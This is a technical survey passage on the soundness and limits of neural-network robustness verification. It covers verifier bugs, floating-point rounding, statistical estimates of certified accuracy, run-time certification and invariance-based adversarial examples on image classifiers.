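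SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with known counterexamples that attacks can't easily find. Zhou and colleagues chose a random point close to the edge of the norm ball and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they used adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of the ball correctly. They kept a counterexample only if it survived strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. They ended up with 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

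The misclassified regions are tiny. In one network with ε = 0.5, the hidden counterexamples were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified input that an attack could find.

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou on these networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both produced false proofs for two convolutional networks with average pooling, which replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. The 2023 version of Marabou produced false proofs for one network with hyperbolic tangent units and for two vision transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced none.

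The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. It treated every pooling layer as if its patches never overlapped or left gaps. When they did, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. The library's developers have since fixed the bug, but agreement between verifiers that share code is still weak evidence that a proof is correct. SuperSimple, the baseline in the 2026 competition, also relies on auto_LiRPA.

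None of the tools produced a false proof for the four fully-connected networks, which contain 31 of the hidden counterexamples. This is reassuring, since matrix multiplication and the ReLU are the oldest and most heavily used parts of these programs. However, a tool that times out also produces no false proof, so the absence of false proofs on hard instances does not show that the code is correct.

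Competition results are similarly limited, because the organisers can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they already know the right answer. The number of recorded errors is therefore a minimum. Almost all of NeuralSAT's penalties in 2026 were on one benchmark, which makes a fault in how the tool handles that benchmark more likely than scattered rounding errors.

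Two benchmarks in 2026 served mainly to expose false answers. One was a new version of SoundnessBench, with 60 instances on two networks. The other was Manino's set of logical formulas, half of which have a solution. Ladner and colleagues also describe a check in the tool ACT that takes little compute. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the results stay within the computed bounds. A value outside its bounds reveals an error, but the check misses a wrong bound if no sample crosses it.

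### When a counterexample counts

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but rounding affects this check too. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some tools' reported outputs differed from those of ONNX Runtime, the reference program. They ignored the reported outputs and recalculated them from the inputs.

Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be correct. For example, the small network is robust at ε = 0.74998 because its critical radius is 0.75. But a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would admit (1, −0.75) as a counterexample, because that input gives both classes the same score and is only 0.00002 outside the ball.

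According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs in 2026, so a counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output misses the required violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools aren't penalised.

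At ε = 0.74998, the input (1, −0.74998) lies inside the ball and has a margin of 0.00004. A tool that submitted this input as a counterexample would earn full points even though the network classifies it correctly, and so would a tool that proved robustness. The rule avoids penalizing tools for small numerical differences, but it sometimes rewards a wrong answer.

A verifier can also be penalized for a correct proof. At ε = 0.74999995, the input (1, −0.74999994) satisfies the specification in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic gives both classes a score of 1.75. This tie would count as a valid counterexample, so a verifier that had correctly proved robustness for real numbers would receive the penalty for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds its results. Using one fixed version of that program makes the verdicts reproducible, but other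 software could still reach a different verdict on a borderline input.

### Outward rounding

A verifier can allow for rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For example, in (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216, the sum lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, which are neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers. After the subtraction, the result lies between 0 and 2. This range includes both the exact answer, 1, and the computer's answer, 0.

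The method adds little computation to bound propagation and loosens the bounds only slightly. Singh and colleagues designed DeepZ and DeepPoly to account for floating-point error. PyRAT's developers also claim floating-point soundness, but their 2026 description limits the claim to calculations on a CPU. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU in that year's competition, so the claim may not cover all of its answers there.

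Outward rounding has to cover the order of operations that the deployed network uses. Suppose the verifier subtracts a large number from itself and then adds 1. It gets exactly 0 and then exactly 1, so there is nothing to round and its range is from 1 to 1. If the network adds the 1 to the large number before subtracting, the 1 can be lost to rounding, which gives a result of 0, outside the verifier's range.

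A standard result in numerical analysis removes the dependence on order. When a computer adds $n$ products in 32-bit arithmetic, the total rounding error is at most about

$$\frac{n}{2^{24}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i x_i|,$$

whatever the order. For a unit with 784 inputs, this is about 0.005% of the sum of the absolute products. If the verifier adds this allowance at every unit, the proof covers every order of addition. The allowance also gives some protection against networks designed to deceive, because very large weights that nearly cancel make it very large, and the verifier then answers "unknown".

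Accounting for rounding errors usually reduces the certified radius only slightly. If these errors could change the small network's margin by at most 0.0001, the verifier would have to prove a margin above 0.0001 instead of above 0, and the radius would fall from 0.75 to 0.74995. Jia and Rinard warn against using an arbitrary safety buffer instead, such as verifying at ε = 0.1 and then claiming robustness at 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the buffer covers the error. The formula above assumes that the software multiplies and adds directly. The Winograd method or a lower-precision processor would need a separate analysis, so Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers specify which implementations their proofs cover.

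Complete verifiers would need to round outward both in the optimiser and in the calculations that prepare its constraints. Exact arithmetic with fractions would avoid rounding in the verifier, but Jia and Rinard expected it to be too slow for networks. Its results would also strictly apply only to a network that ran in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered this.

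### Checked proofs and verified certifiers

A verifier can also write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Suppose the small network had a counterexample at ε = 0.7, so that $1.5 + h_1 - h_2 \le 0$ for some input in the ball. The proof that this is impossible has two cases:

- If $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, the constraint $h_1 \ge x_1 + x_2$ gives $1.5 + 2x_2 \le 0$. Adding twice the constraint $x_2 \ge -0.7$ gives $0.1 \le 0$, which is false.
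- If $h_2 = 0$, the constraint $h_1 \ge 0$ gives $1.5 \le 0$, which is also false.

The verifier records the split and, for each case, which constraints to add and how many times. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole ball and does the additions with exact fractions. It does not need to repeat the search, and a rounding error during the search can at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects.

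Isac and colleagues added proof production of this kind to Marabou in 2022. Zhou and colleagues say its main limitation is that it works for one particular verifier and can't test most others. The proof also grows with the number of cases, so a search with a million cases leaves a million contradictions to store and check. And the checker needs a correct description of the network. If it took its constraints from code that misread a pooling layer, it could approve a proof about the wrong network.

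Another approach is to prove the verifier's code correct. Tobler and colleagues did this in 2025 for a certifier based on Lipschitz bounds, using Dafny, a programming language whose tools check code against a formal specification. Lipschitz bounds suit this purpose because the calculation is short, but they can be loose. For the small network, the product of layer norms certifies only half the critical radius. It would take far more work to prove the correctness of a tool such as α,β-CROWN, which combines GPU code, branch and bound, and a commercial optimiser.

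### Verifying the floating-point program

A theorem about real numbers does not cover the deployed network, which computes in floating point, even if the proof has been checked or the certifier verified. The most direct remedy is to verify the floating-point program itself, with every rounding step in its actual order. Satisfiability solvers can in principle represent floating-point arithmetic exactly, but Jia and Rinard note that the ones used for neural networks did not, for speed. Each rounding step is a small non-linear function. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units has about 269,000 multiplications and as many additions, but only 512 ReLUs. A verifier that handled rounding steps as exactly as ReLUs would therefore face about a thousand times as many non-linear steps.

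The result would also be valid only for one implementation. Zombori and colleagues argue that if the hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and the number of orders can grow exponentially.

Designers can avoid the problem by quantising the network, so that every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every activation is a multiple of another. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of the product of the two steps. If that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. Every implementation within the error limit then computes the same function, and a proof about that function holds for all of them. However, a quantised network is more restricted and needs its own training and verification methods, which in 2020 were much less developed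 than those for ordinary networks.

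## Inputs that were never checked

A certificate covers one norm ball around one input. The ball contains infinitely many inputs, but hardly any of them are images anyone will later want to classify. Two people's sevens have strokes in different places, so some pixels are black in one image and white in the other, and the ℓ∞ distance between the images is close to 1. Balls with ε = 0.1 around all 60,000 MNIST training images would therefore contain almost no new handwritten digits. A claim about new images needs either a statistical argument or a proof of a different property.

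### From a sample to a population

Suppose a verifier proves robustness at some ε for 93 of 100 randomly chosen test images. The proofs are certain for those 93 images, but they only give an estimate of the share of all such images that the verifier could certify. A 95% confidence interval for this share runs from about 86% to 97%. If the true share were at the lower end, a sample of 100 would contain 93 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, 93 or fewer would be equally rare. With 9,300 successes out of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 92.5% and 93.5%.

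Samples are much less informative about rare failures. Even if the verifier certifies all 100 sampled images, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of the population that lacks a proof is about 3%. For $n$ images without a failure, the bound is about $3/n$. Showing that at most one image in 10,000 lacks a proof would take about 30,000 random images without a failure, three times the size of the MNIST test set.

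Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as a probability over the input distribution, and note that researchers can observe this distribution only through a finite test set. The interval computed from that set is valid only if future inputs come from the same distribution. A larger sample of neatly scanned digits does not make the result apply to digits photographed at an angle.

The sample also has to be random. Following an earlier study, Bosman and colleagues used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of MNIST. According to LeCun, Cortes and Burges, the first 5,000 MNIST test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so the first 100 may make a network look more robust than it is on the whole test set.

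### Training images and test images

Training can move the decision boundary away from the training images, so their critical radii could be larger than those of new images. Bosman and colleagues tested this on 12 fully-connected MNIST networks with standard training. They compared the radii of the two sets using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the ε where the share of images with a radius up to ε differs most between the sets. They found no significant difference for any network, and suggest that the training images are therefore enough to analyse a network's overall robustness.

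The evidence for this is limited, because finding no significant difference does not prove that the distributions are the same. After leaving out misclassified images, the researchers had between 76 and 100 images per set. With 97 images in each set, a difference has to reach about 20 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. A network could therefore be robust at some ε for 80% of the sampled training images and only 65% of the test images, and the difference would not be significant.

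The average radius was 3% to 11% smaller on the test images for ten of the networks, and the same for the other two. All 12 networks were tested on the same images, so these images may have been slightly harder, but a small effect of training would also produce this difference.

Another comparison suggests that training does affect the radii. Bosman and colleagues measured whether two networks tend to have large radii on the same images. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two networks rank the images by radius in the same order, averaged 0.55 on the training images and 0.39 on the test images. They conclude that training tends to make networks similarly robust on the same training images, but that this only partly carries over to new images.

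### The shape of the distribution

Bosman and colleagues also tested whether the radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The test did not reject this distribution for 11 of the 12 networks. If the radii did follow it, researchers could estimate two numbers from a modest sample and use them to predict the share of robust images at every ε, instead of verifying large numbers of inputs.

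However, samples of about 100 images are too small to distinguish well between similar shapes. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether certified radii follow a normal distribution, using 100 correctly classified inputs for each of 34 networks. The test did not reject a normal distribution for 25 of the networks. A normal distribution cannot be exactly right, since it gives some probability to negative radii. The two studies used different networks and tests, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither establishes the shape.

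For five of their networks, Bosman and colleagues computed the radii of 400 more training images, and the larger samples no longer passed the test for a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples, especially when the radii come in steps of 0.002. The steps may well contribute, but a larger sample also reveals real departures that a smaller one misses, so the radii may be only roughly log-normal. The test also rejected a log-normal distribution for the radii of test images on adversarially trained fully-connected MNIST networks.

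The worst case depends on the smallest radii, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is insensitive to them. One very fragile image among 95 changes the measured share of images below a given radius by only about one percentage point. For the network relu_9_200, the training images had a mean radius of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with these values puts about one image in 7 million below 0.005. Yet in samples of 95 training images and 97 test images, the smallest certified radius was 0.003 in both, and the next value tested was 0.005. Unless time-outs made both of these bounds too low, very fragile images are far more common than the log-normal distribution predicts.

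The smallest radius in a sample is a poor estimate of the worst case because it depends on a single image. For one network it was 0.013 on the training images and 0.005 on the test images, while for another it was 0.001 and 0.011.

### Properties that cover every input

A proof of global robustness would apply to all inputs and make sampling unnecessary. In its simplest form, the property requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class. No network that assigns more than one class can satisfy this, because inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. The small network assigns class A to (1, −0.74) and class B to (1, −0.76), which are 0.02 apart.

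Liu and colleagues limit the requirement to inputs that a person can recognise and the network classifies correctly. Each of these must have a radius of at least some threshold. They consider this nearly impossible to verify, because the input space is huge and no formula determines which images a person would recognise.

In 2021, Leino and colleagues proposed a version that lets the network abstain. Two inputs within ε of each other must not get different classes, but the network may classify one and abstain on the other. A Lipschitz bound $K$ on the difference between any two scores guarantees this if the network answers only when the highest score leads by more than $K\varepsilon$. Every input that gets an answer then has a certified radius of at least ε.

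In the small network, the margin changes at a rate of at most 2, so $K = 2$ is valid for all inputs. For ε = 0.1, the network would abstain whenever the lead is 0.2 or less. With $x_1$ fixed at 1, this happens for $x_2$ between −0.85 and −0.65, a strip around the boundary at −0.75.

The proof covers every input, but it does not guarantee that the network answers often enough to be useful, since a network that always abstains also has the property. A loose Lipschitz bound can cause needless abstentions. The product of layer norms gives $K = 4$ for the small network, so at ε = 0.4 the network would abstain on (1, 0), even though the critical radius there is 0.75. Estimating how often a network answers on real inputs still requires a sample.

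In 2024, Athavale and colleagues restricted the requirement to confident predictions. If the network's confidence at an input exceeds a chosen threshold, every input within ε must get the same class. The confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two classes and a lead of $m$, the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-m})$. In the small network, a confidence above 90% requires a lead of at least 2.2. Since the lead changes at a rate of at most 2, every such input keeps its class within a distance of about 1.1.

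This guarantee depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores in the small network by 10 doesn't change any classification, but a lead of 0.22 in the original scores is then enough for 90% confidence, so the guaranteed distance falls from 1.1 to 0.11.

Properties about pairs of inputs are also harder to verify, because the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once and the inputs range over the whole input space instead of a small box. Few units then have a fixed sign, so the verifier has to split many more cases. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to verify a global property that did not involve human judgement, but it succeeded only on networks with a few dozen units. A single pair of meaningless images can also refute such a property, even if the network behaves well on all real images.

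### Sampling inputs from a generative model

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, try to exclude meaningless images by using a generative model, which is a network that turns random numbers into realistic images. For each class $c$ they use a generator $G_c$, and they call a classifier $C$ globally robust if

$$P_z\big(C(G_c(z')) = c \ \text{ for all } z' \text{ with } \|z' - z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

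where $z$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. The perturbation applies to these numbers instead of the pixels, so it produces a slightly different drawing of the digit.

The quality of this definition depends on the generator, which has to produce a wide variety of realistic images and turn nearby random numbers into similar ones. To check the realism, Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who identified 96 of them correctly.

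A verifier would estimate the probability by sampling many values of $z$ and proving local robustness around each one, treating the generator and the classifier as a single network. Fijalkow and Gupta expected this to need tens of thousands of proofs, each taking between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, which they judged too slow for comparing classifiers. At one minute each, 10,000 proofs would take about a week. But if the true probability is near 95%, about 1,800 samples are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point, so the method may take less time than they expected. The result would still be a statistical estimate, and it would apply only to images like those from the generator.

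Fijalkow and Gupta instead measured how many generated images each classifier got right without any perturbation. All of their classifiers were more than 99% accurate on the MNIST test set. On images from generators trained with rotated, sheared and shifted digits, their accuracy fell to between 92.8% and 97.7%. A change in the input distribution can thus affect accuracy far more than the sampling error of a large test set.

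### Certifying each input as it arrives

A system can also compute a certificate for each input it receives. Because the correct class is unknown, the verifier measures the margin relative to the predicted class. The proof protects against small changes by an attacker, but the prediction may still be wrong. Suppose an attacker may have changed the original input by up to $r$. If the received input has a certified radius of at least $r$, its certified norm ball contains the original, so the network would have given the original the same class. If the verifier cannot certify this radius, the system abstains.

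An attacker can still force the system to abstain. For $r = 0.7$, the small network would answer on the original input (1, 0), because its critical radius is 0.75. An attacker who moves the input to (1, −0.7) does not change the class, but the new input is 0.05 from the boundary, so the system has to abstain. If the original input has a critical radius of $R$, any input within $r$ of it has a critical radius of at least $R - r$. The system is sure to answer only if $R$ is at least $2r$ and the verifier is precise enough to prove the radius. For (1, 0), $r$ can be at most 0.375.

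Speed is the main obstacle to certification at run time. Liu and colleagues timed a complete verifier on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 units. It took 11 seconds on average to check one value of ε, whereas an incomplete verifier based on zonotopes took about a quarter of a second. When the incomplete verifier certified a radius, it was between 44% and 100% of the exact value. Brau and colleagues consider complete verification too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size. A Lipschitz bound avoids this delay because it needs only one forward pass per input.

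Liu and colleagues also use the radius to detect errors, because misclassified inputs tend to have smaller radii than correctly classified ones. On the network above, the average certified radius was 0.0227 for correctly classified images, 0.0056 for misclassified ones and 0.0020 for adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack. This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so its results lie just beyond the decision boundary. On a convolutional MNIST network, rejecting every input with a certified radius below 0.01 removed all of these adversarial examples, 75% of the misclassified test images and only 3% of the correctly classified ones.

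Rejecting inputs with a small radius is a statistical filter but offers no proof against attacks larger than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the certificate rules out only changes of up to 0.01, while some of the attacks in the experiment changed pixels by 0.05 or 0.1. Attackers could also look for misclassified inputs further beyond the boundary, where the radius is larger. Liu and colleagues believe such inputs are hard to find on an accurate network, but they did not test an attack designed to find them. On their CIFAR-10 network, which was 74% accurate, examples from a simple gradient attack had about the same radii as correctly classified images.

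### Guarantees that hold on average

Another way to make run-time certification cheaper is to accept a small rate of false approvals. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, do this for large image models and perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm. They start from randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote over the network's predictions. If a class wins a share $p$ of the votes under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a perturbation of ℓ2 size $r$ cannot reduce this share below

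$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As long as this value is above one half, the class keeps its majority. The bound works for any network, but estimating $p$ typically takes about 2,000 forward passes per input.

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the repeated passes with a simple rule called a proxy. It approves a prediction if the score of the predicted class on a single noisy copy is above a threshold λ. They choose the threshold in three steps:

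1. They collect $n$ typical inputs, between 200 and 500 in their experiments, that the network has not seen in training. The inputs need no labels.
2. They run the full smoothing certificate on each one. An input that passes cannot lead to a false approval, because no allowed perturbation changes its class.
3. They add noise to each input and count how many of the uncertified ones the proxy would approve at each threshold. Calling this number $k(\lambda)$, they choose the lowest threshold for which
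$$\frac{1 + k(\lambda)}{n + 1} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - r/\sigma\big).$$

Here α is the acceptable false-approval rate, 5% by default. The limit on the right is lower than α because an attacker can raise the chance of approval by perturbing the input. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% for $r = 0.14$ and 0.4% for $r = 0.5$. For $r = 0.75$ it is 0.08%, but with 500 inputs the left side is never below 0.2%, so the proxy would have to reject everything. This is consistent with the lack of results for this version at that radius.

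The table shows results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 2,048 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The first two columns of percentages include approved predictions that are wrong even without a perturbation.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified by smoothing (%) | Approved by the proxy (%) | Measured false-approval rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 64.9 | 46.3 | 1.25 |
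| 0.50 | 54.7 | 29.0 | 0.26 |

The proxy needs one forward pass, plus 50 to determine the predicted class, compared with 2,000 for smoothing. A system can run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. At $r = 0.14$, this combination approved 72.4% of the images with an average of 829 passes. That is 2.3 percentage points more than smoothing alone, but smoothing could not certify the extra images.

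The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs, calibration sets and random noise. At most 5% of all inputs should be ones where an attacker changes the class and the proxy still approves the prediction. Because this limit applies to all inputs rather than to approvals, a proxy that approves 29% of inputs could be wrong in 17% of those approvals without breaking the guarantee, although the measured rate was far lower. An unlucky calibration set can also push the rate over all inputs above 5%. A vision transformer with no perturbation had a rate of 5.79%.

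The calibration inputs must come from the same distribution as the original inputs that the system will receive. An attacker may perturb the inputs it receives but must not choose which ones arrive. The false-approval rate may exceed 5% for some classes, so an attacker who submits only images from those classes could push the overall rate above the limit without breaking any individual certificate used for calibration. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for tasks that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

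## What remains possible inside and outside the certified region

People often read a proof that the class cannot change within ε as a proof that the classifier is secure against small changes. That conclusion needs four further premises:

1. The deployed network computes the function that the verifier analysed.
2. The network classifies the original input correctly.
3. The true class is the same everywhere in the norm ball.
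4. The attacker cannot move the input out of the ball.

Rounding and software errors can make the deployed network differ from the verifier's version of it, and a claim about the whole classifier must also cover inputs that nobody verified. The other three premises concern the correct labels and the attacker's abilities. No verifier can establish these, however precise it is, because it works only with the weights and the ball.

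A valid certificate does not always guarantee that a classifier's prediction stays the same. Bindra (2026) reports in *When Certificates Fail* that an attack with ε = 0.25 lowered the accuracy of EEGNet, a classifier of brain signals, by 25.7% while a certificate stayed valid for all nine subjects. That certificate only limited how far the scores could move, so the result is not a counterexample to a certified radius, which requires the possible change to be smaller than the margin. Similarly, the product of layer norms in the small network limits the change in the margin to 4 when ε = 1. This bound is correct but useless at (1, 0), where the margin is only 1.5.

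### Certified but wrong

A constant classifier gives every input the same class, so a verifier that ignores the correct label can certify it at every input for every ε. On MNIST, a network that always predicted "1" would have a certificate for every test image but classify about 11% of them correctly.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, use a noisy version of this classifier to argue that certificates do not amount to security. Under randomized smoothing, it gives one fixed class 75% of the votes on every input. If the remaining 25% all go to a single rival, the usual formula yields a certified ℓ2 radius of

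$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.75) - \Phi^{-1}(0.25)\big) \approx 0.67\,\sigma$$

everywhere, although the predictions contain no information about the inputs.

Their main theorem is that both correct and incorrect predictions can have certificates, so a certificate is not evidence of whether someone has already attacked the input. A certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. That neighbour may be an adversarial example if the original input is clean and correctly classified, or it may be a correctly classified input if an attacker has already pushed the original across the boundary. In the small network, moving (1, 0) to (1, −0.9) changes the prediction from A to B. The new point is 0.15 from the boundary, and a complete verifier would certify class B for every smaller ε.

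Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) found in *Breaking certified defenses* that randomized smoothing can certify altered, mislabelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, the altered photographs had an average certified radius of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for natural photographs at the same noise level. The alterations were larger than the certified radii, so the certificates were still true. On ImageNet at the higher noise levels, the altered photographs had smaller radii than natural ones. Filtering out inputs with a small radius, as Liu and colleagues did, may therefore catch many attacks, but Cullen and colleagues are right to call the link between small radii and attacks a heuristic.

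Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had already proved a theorem that seems to contradict Cullen and colleagues. The theorem, which underlies run-time certification, guarantees that if a system abstains whenever it cannot certify an input up to the attacker's full perturbation limit, no attack has changed the class of any input it does classify.

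Both theorems hold because only the second assumes a limit on the attacker. If the network correctly classifies the original input and its critical radius is $R$, an attacked input with a different class and a certified radius of $r$ must be at least $R + r$ away from the original. Otherwise the two balls would overlap, and the network would have to give inputs in the overlap two classes. For (1, −0.9), the distance of 0.9 is exactly 0.75 + 0.15. A system designed for attacks of up to 0.9 would need a certified radius of 0.9 there, so it would abstain. Cullen and colleagues accept that the class cannot change if the certificate covers a known limit on the attacker. The disagreement is largely about how often anyone knows that limit.

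A prediction can be wrong even when its certified perturbation bound is known. If the network misclassifies the original input, a certified answer on the attacked version is wrong too. *MRCert* (2026), a paper on attacks that cover a small patch of an image, describes this as a way for attackers to obtain certificates for wrong predictions. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require the true label at run time, and that no current approach comes close.

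On a test set, where the labels are known, certified accuracy does not count misclassified inputs, so the constant classifier scores 11% instead of 100%. Mangal and colleagues prove that when an attacker perturbs the inputs by up to ε, the classifier's accuracy is at least its certified accuracy on the original inputs. The proof assumes that the true class never changes within ε of an input. If an input counts towards certified accuracy, the prediction doesn't change within ε either, so it remains correct. Inputs without a certificate can only raise the accuracy.

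This answers the objection about constant classifiers, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular prediction. Suppose that out of 1,000 inputs, a network classifies 950 correctly with a certificate and 20 incorrectly with a certificate, and the other 30 have no certificate. Its certified accuracy is 95%. In deployment, the operator sees 970 certificates and can't tell which 20 are for wrong answers. An attacker who can choose the inputs may not need to perturb anything, since submitting images like those 20 is enough.

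Cullen and colleagues also warn that published certificates can inform an attacker, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. They accept in principle that an incomplete guarantee is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to lead users to neglect other protections, which they call security theatre. They support this prediction with argument and a comparison with privacy guarantees. They have no data on how users of certified models react, and they call for research on the question.

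### When the true class changes inside the ball

Any image with pixel values from 0 to 1 can become uniformly grey without any pixel changing by more than 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the norm balls around all images therefore contain the same grey image. A network assigns this image only one class, so it cannot be both correct and robust at two images of different classes. The highest possible certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5 is therefore the share of the most common digit, about 11%, which a classifier that always predicts that digit achieves.

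The same reasoning applies to any two inputs of different classes. If the distance between them is $D$, their midpoint lies in both balls once ε reaches $D/2$, and no network can then be correct and robust at both. For MNIST images $D$ is usually close to 1, so this argument alone allows certificates for almost any ε below 0.5. But people may see a different digit long before the image reaches the midpoint.

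*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a classifier that first turns pixels below 0.5 black and pixels above 0.5 white. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so the classifier is robust to nearly any change smaller than 0.5. If the stroke of a 1 is dimmed to 0.6 and the remaining strokes of a 4 are drawn at 0.4, a person would probably see a slightly uneven 4. The classifier turns the new strokes black and the old one white, so it still classifies a clean image of a 1.

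An invariance-based adversarial example is an image altered so that its true class changes but the network's prediction does not. A proof of local robustness rules out ordinary adversarial examples, in which the prediction changes but the true class does not, anywhere in the ball it covers. But if the ball contains inputs of another true class, the same proof guarantees that the network misclassifies them.

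In the small network, suppose people would assign every input with $x_2$ below −0.5 to class B. The critical radius at (1, 0) is still 0.75, but a proof for any ε above 0.5 covers inputs where A is the wrong answer, such as (1, −0.6) when ε is at least 0.6. Increasing the critical radius improves the network only until the radius reaches the distance to the nearest input of another true class.

### Measuring excessive invariance with human labels

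To find out how often this happens, researchers have to ask people what they see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered 100 random MNIST test images automatically. For each one, they searched rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits for a close match, then moved the test image towards that match as far as the limit allowed. One of them also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unmodified ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on the same new digit.

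| Alteration | Images with a new agreed digit (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| ε = 0.3, automatic | 21 |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26 |
| ε = 0.4, automatic | 37 |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88 |
| About 26 pixels, changed by any amount | 55 |

Some of these results had appeared in the earlier paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, which reports them inconsistently. Its table gives the same 55% and 21% for the automatic alterations, but its text reports agreement on a new digit for only 48 and 14 of the 100 images. The hand-made images at ε = 0.4 are more convincing, and show that a person can usually turn one digit into another within this limit.

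Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network whose designers had proved a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but matched the new human labels only 63% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from about 53% to 72%, well below 87%. On the 50 images altered by hand, the network agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but 87% is a lower bound on accuracy under attack only if the true class stays the same throughout the ball, and for these images it did not.

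Other robust networks had the same weakness. Among the altered images at ε = 0.3 that changed people's answers, an ordinary network matched people's new answers on 33%, while a network with adversarial training at the same ε matched none. At ε = 0.4, the ordinary network matched 51% and a robust classifier called Binary-ABS matched 8%. Attacks at that ε had failed to fool Binary-ABS on 60% of test images. These percentages come from few images, because most of the automatic alterations did not change people's answers. The ordinary network is not a safer choice, since much smaller perturbations fool it.

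High accuracy on a test set does not rule out the problem. Jacobsen and colleagues describe an artificial task of classifying points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier that ignores ten of the coordinates can still classify nearly every random test point correctly. But changing only those ten coordinates can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

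MNIST allows similar shortcuts because its digits are centred, upright and cleanly drawn. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than 0.5. This count should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts that class fairly well, and changing pixel values by up to 0.4 barely affects it. A network that relies on such a feature can stay accurate on clean images and have a large certified radius. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on rotated and shifted digits, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered images, though those trained for large ε still did worse than an ordinary network. Improving this training further would require more human labelling, because people do not always see the digit that an algorithm was meant to produce. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial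 Examples* (2023) describes one set of retraining experiments for which ten people labelled 500 altered images.

On natural images, certified regions are usually far too small to contain an image that people would label differently. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, while the ImageNet certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues had radii of at most 0.75. Certificates have less room to grow in ℓ∞ before they include such images. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 16/255, or 0.063, made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

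### Choosing the distance

Replacing the norm with a distance that matches human judgement would solve the problem. Such a distance would have to place every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given the distance and one labelled example per class, a program could classify any new input without error by finding the nearest example.

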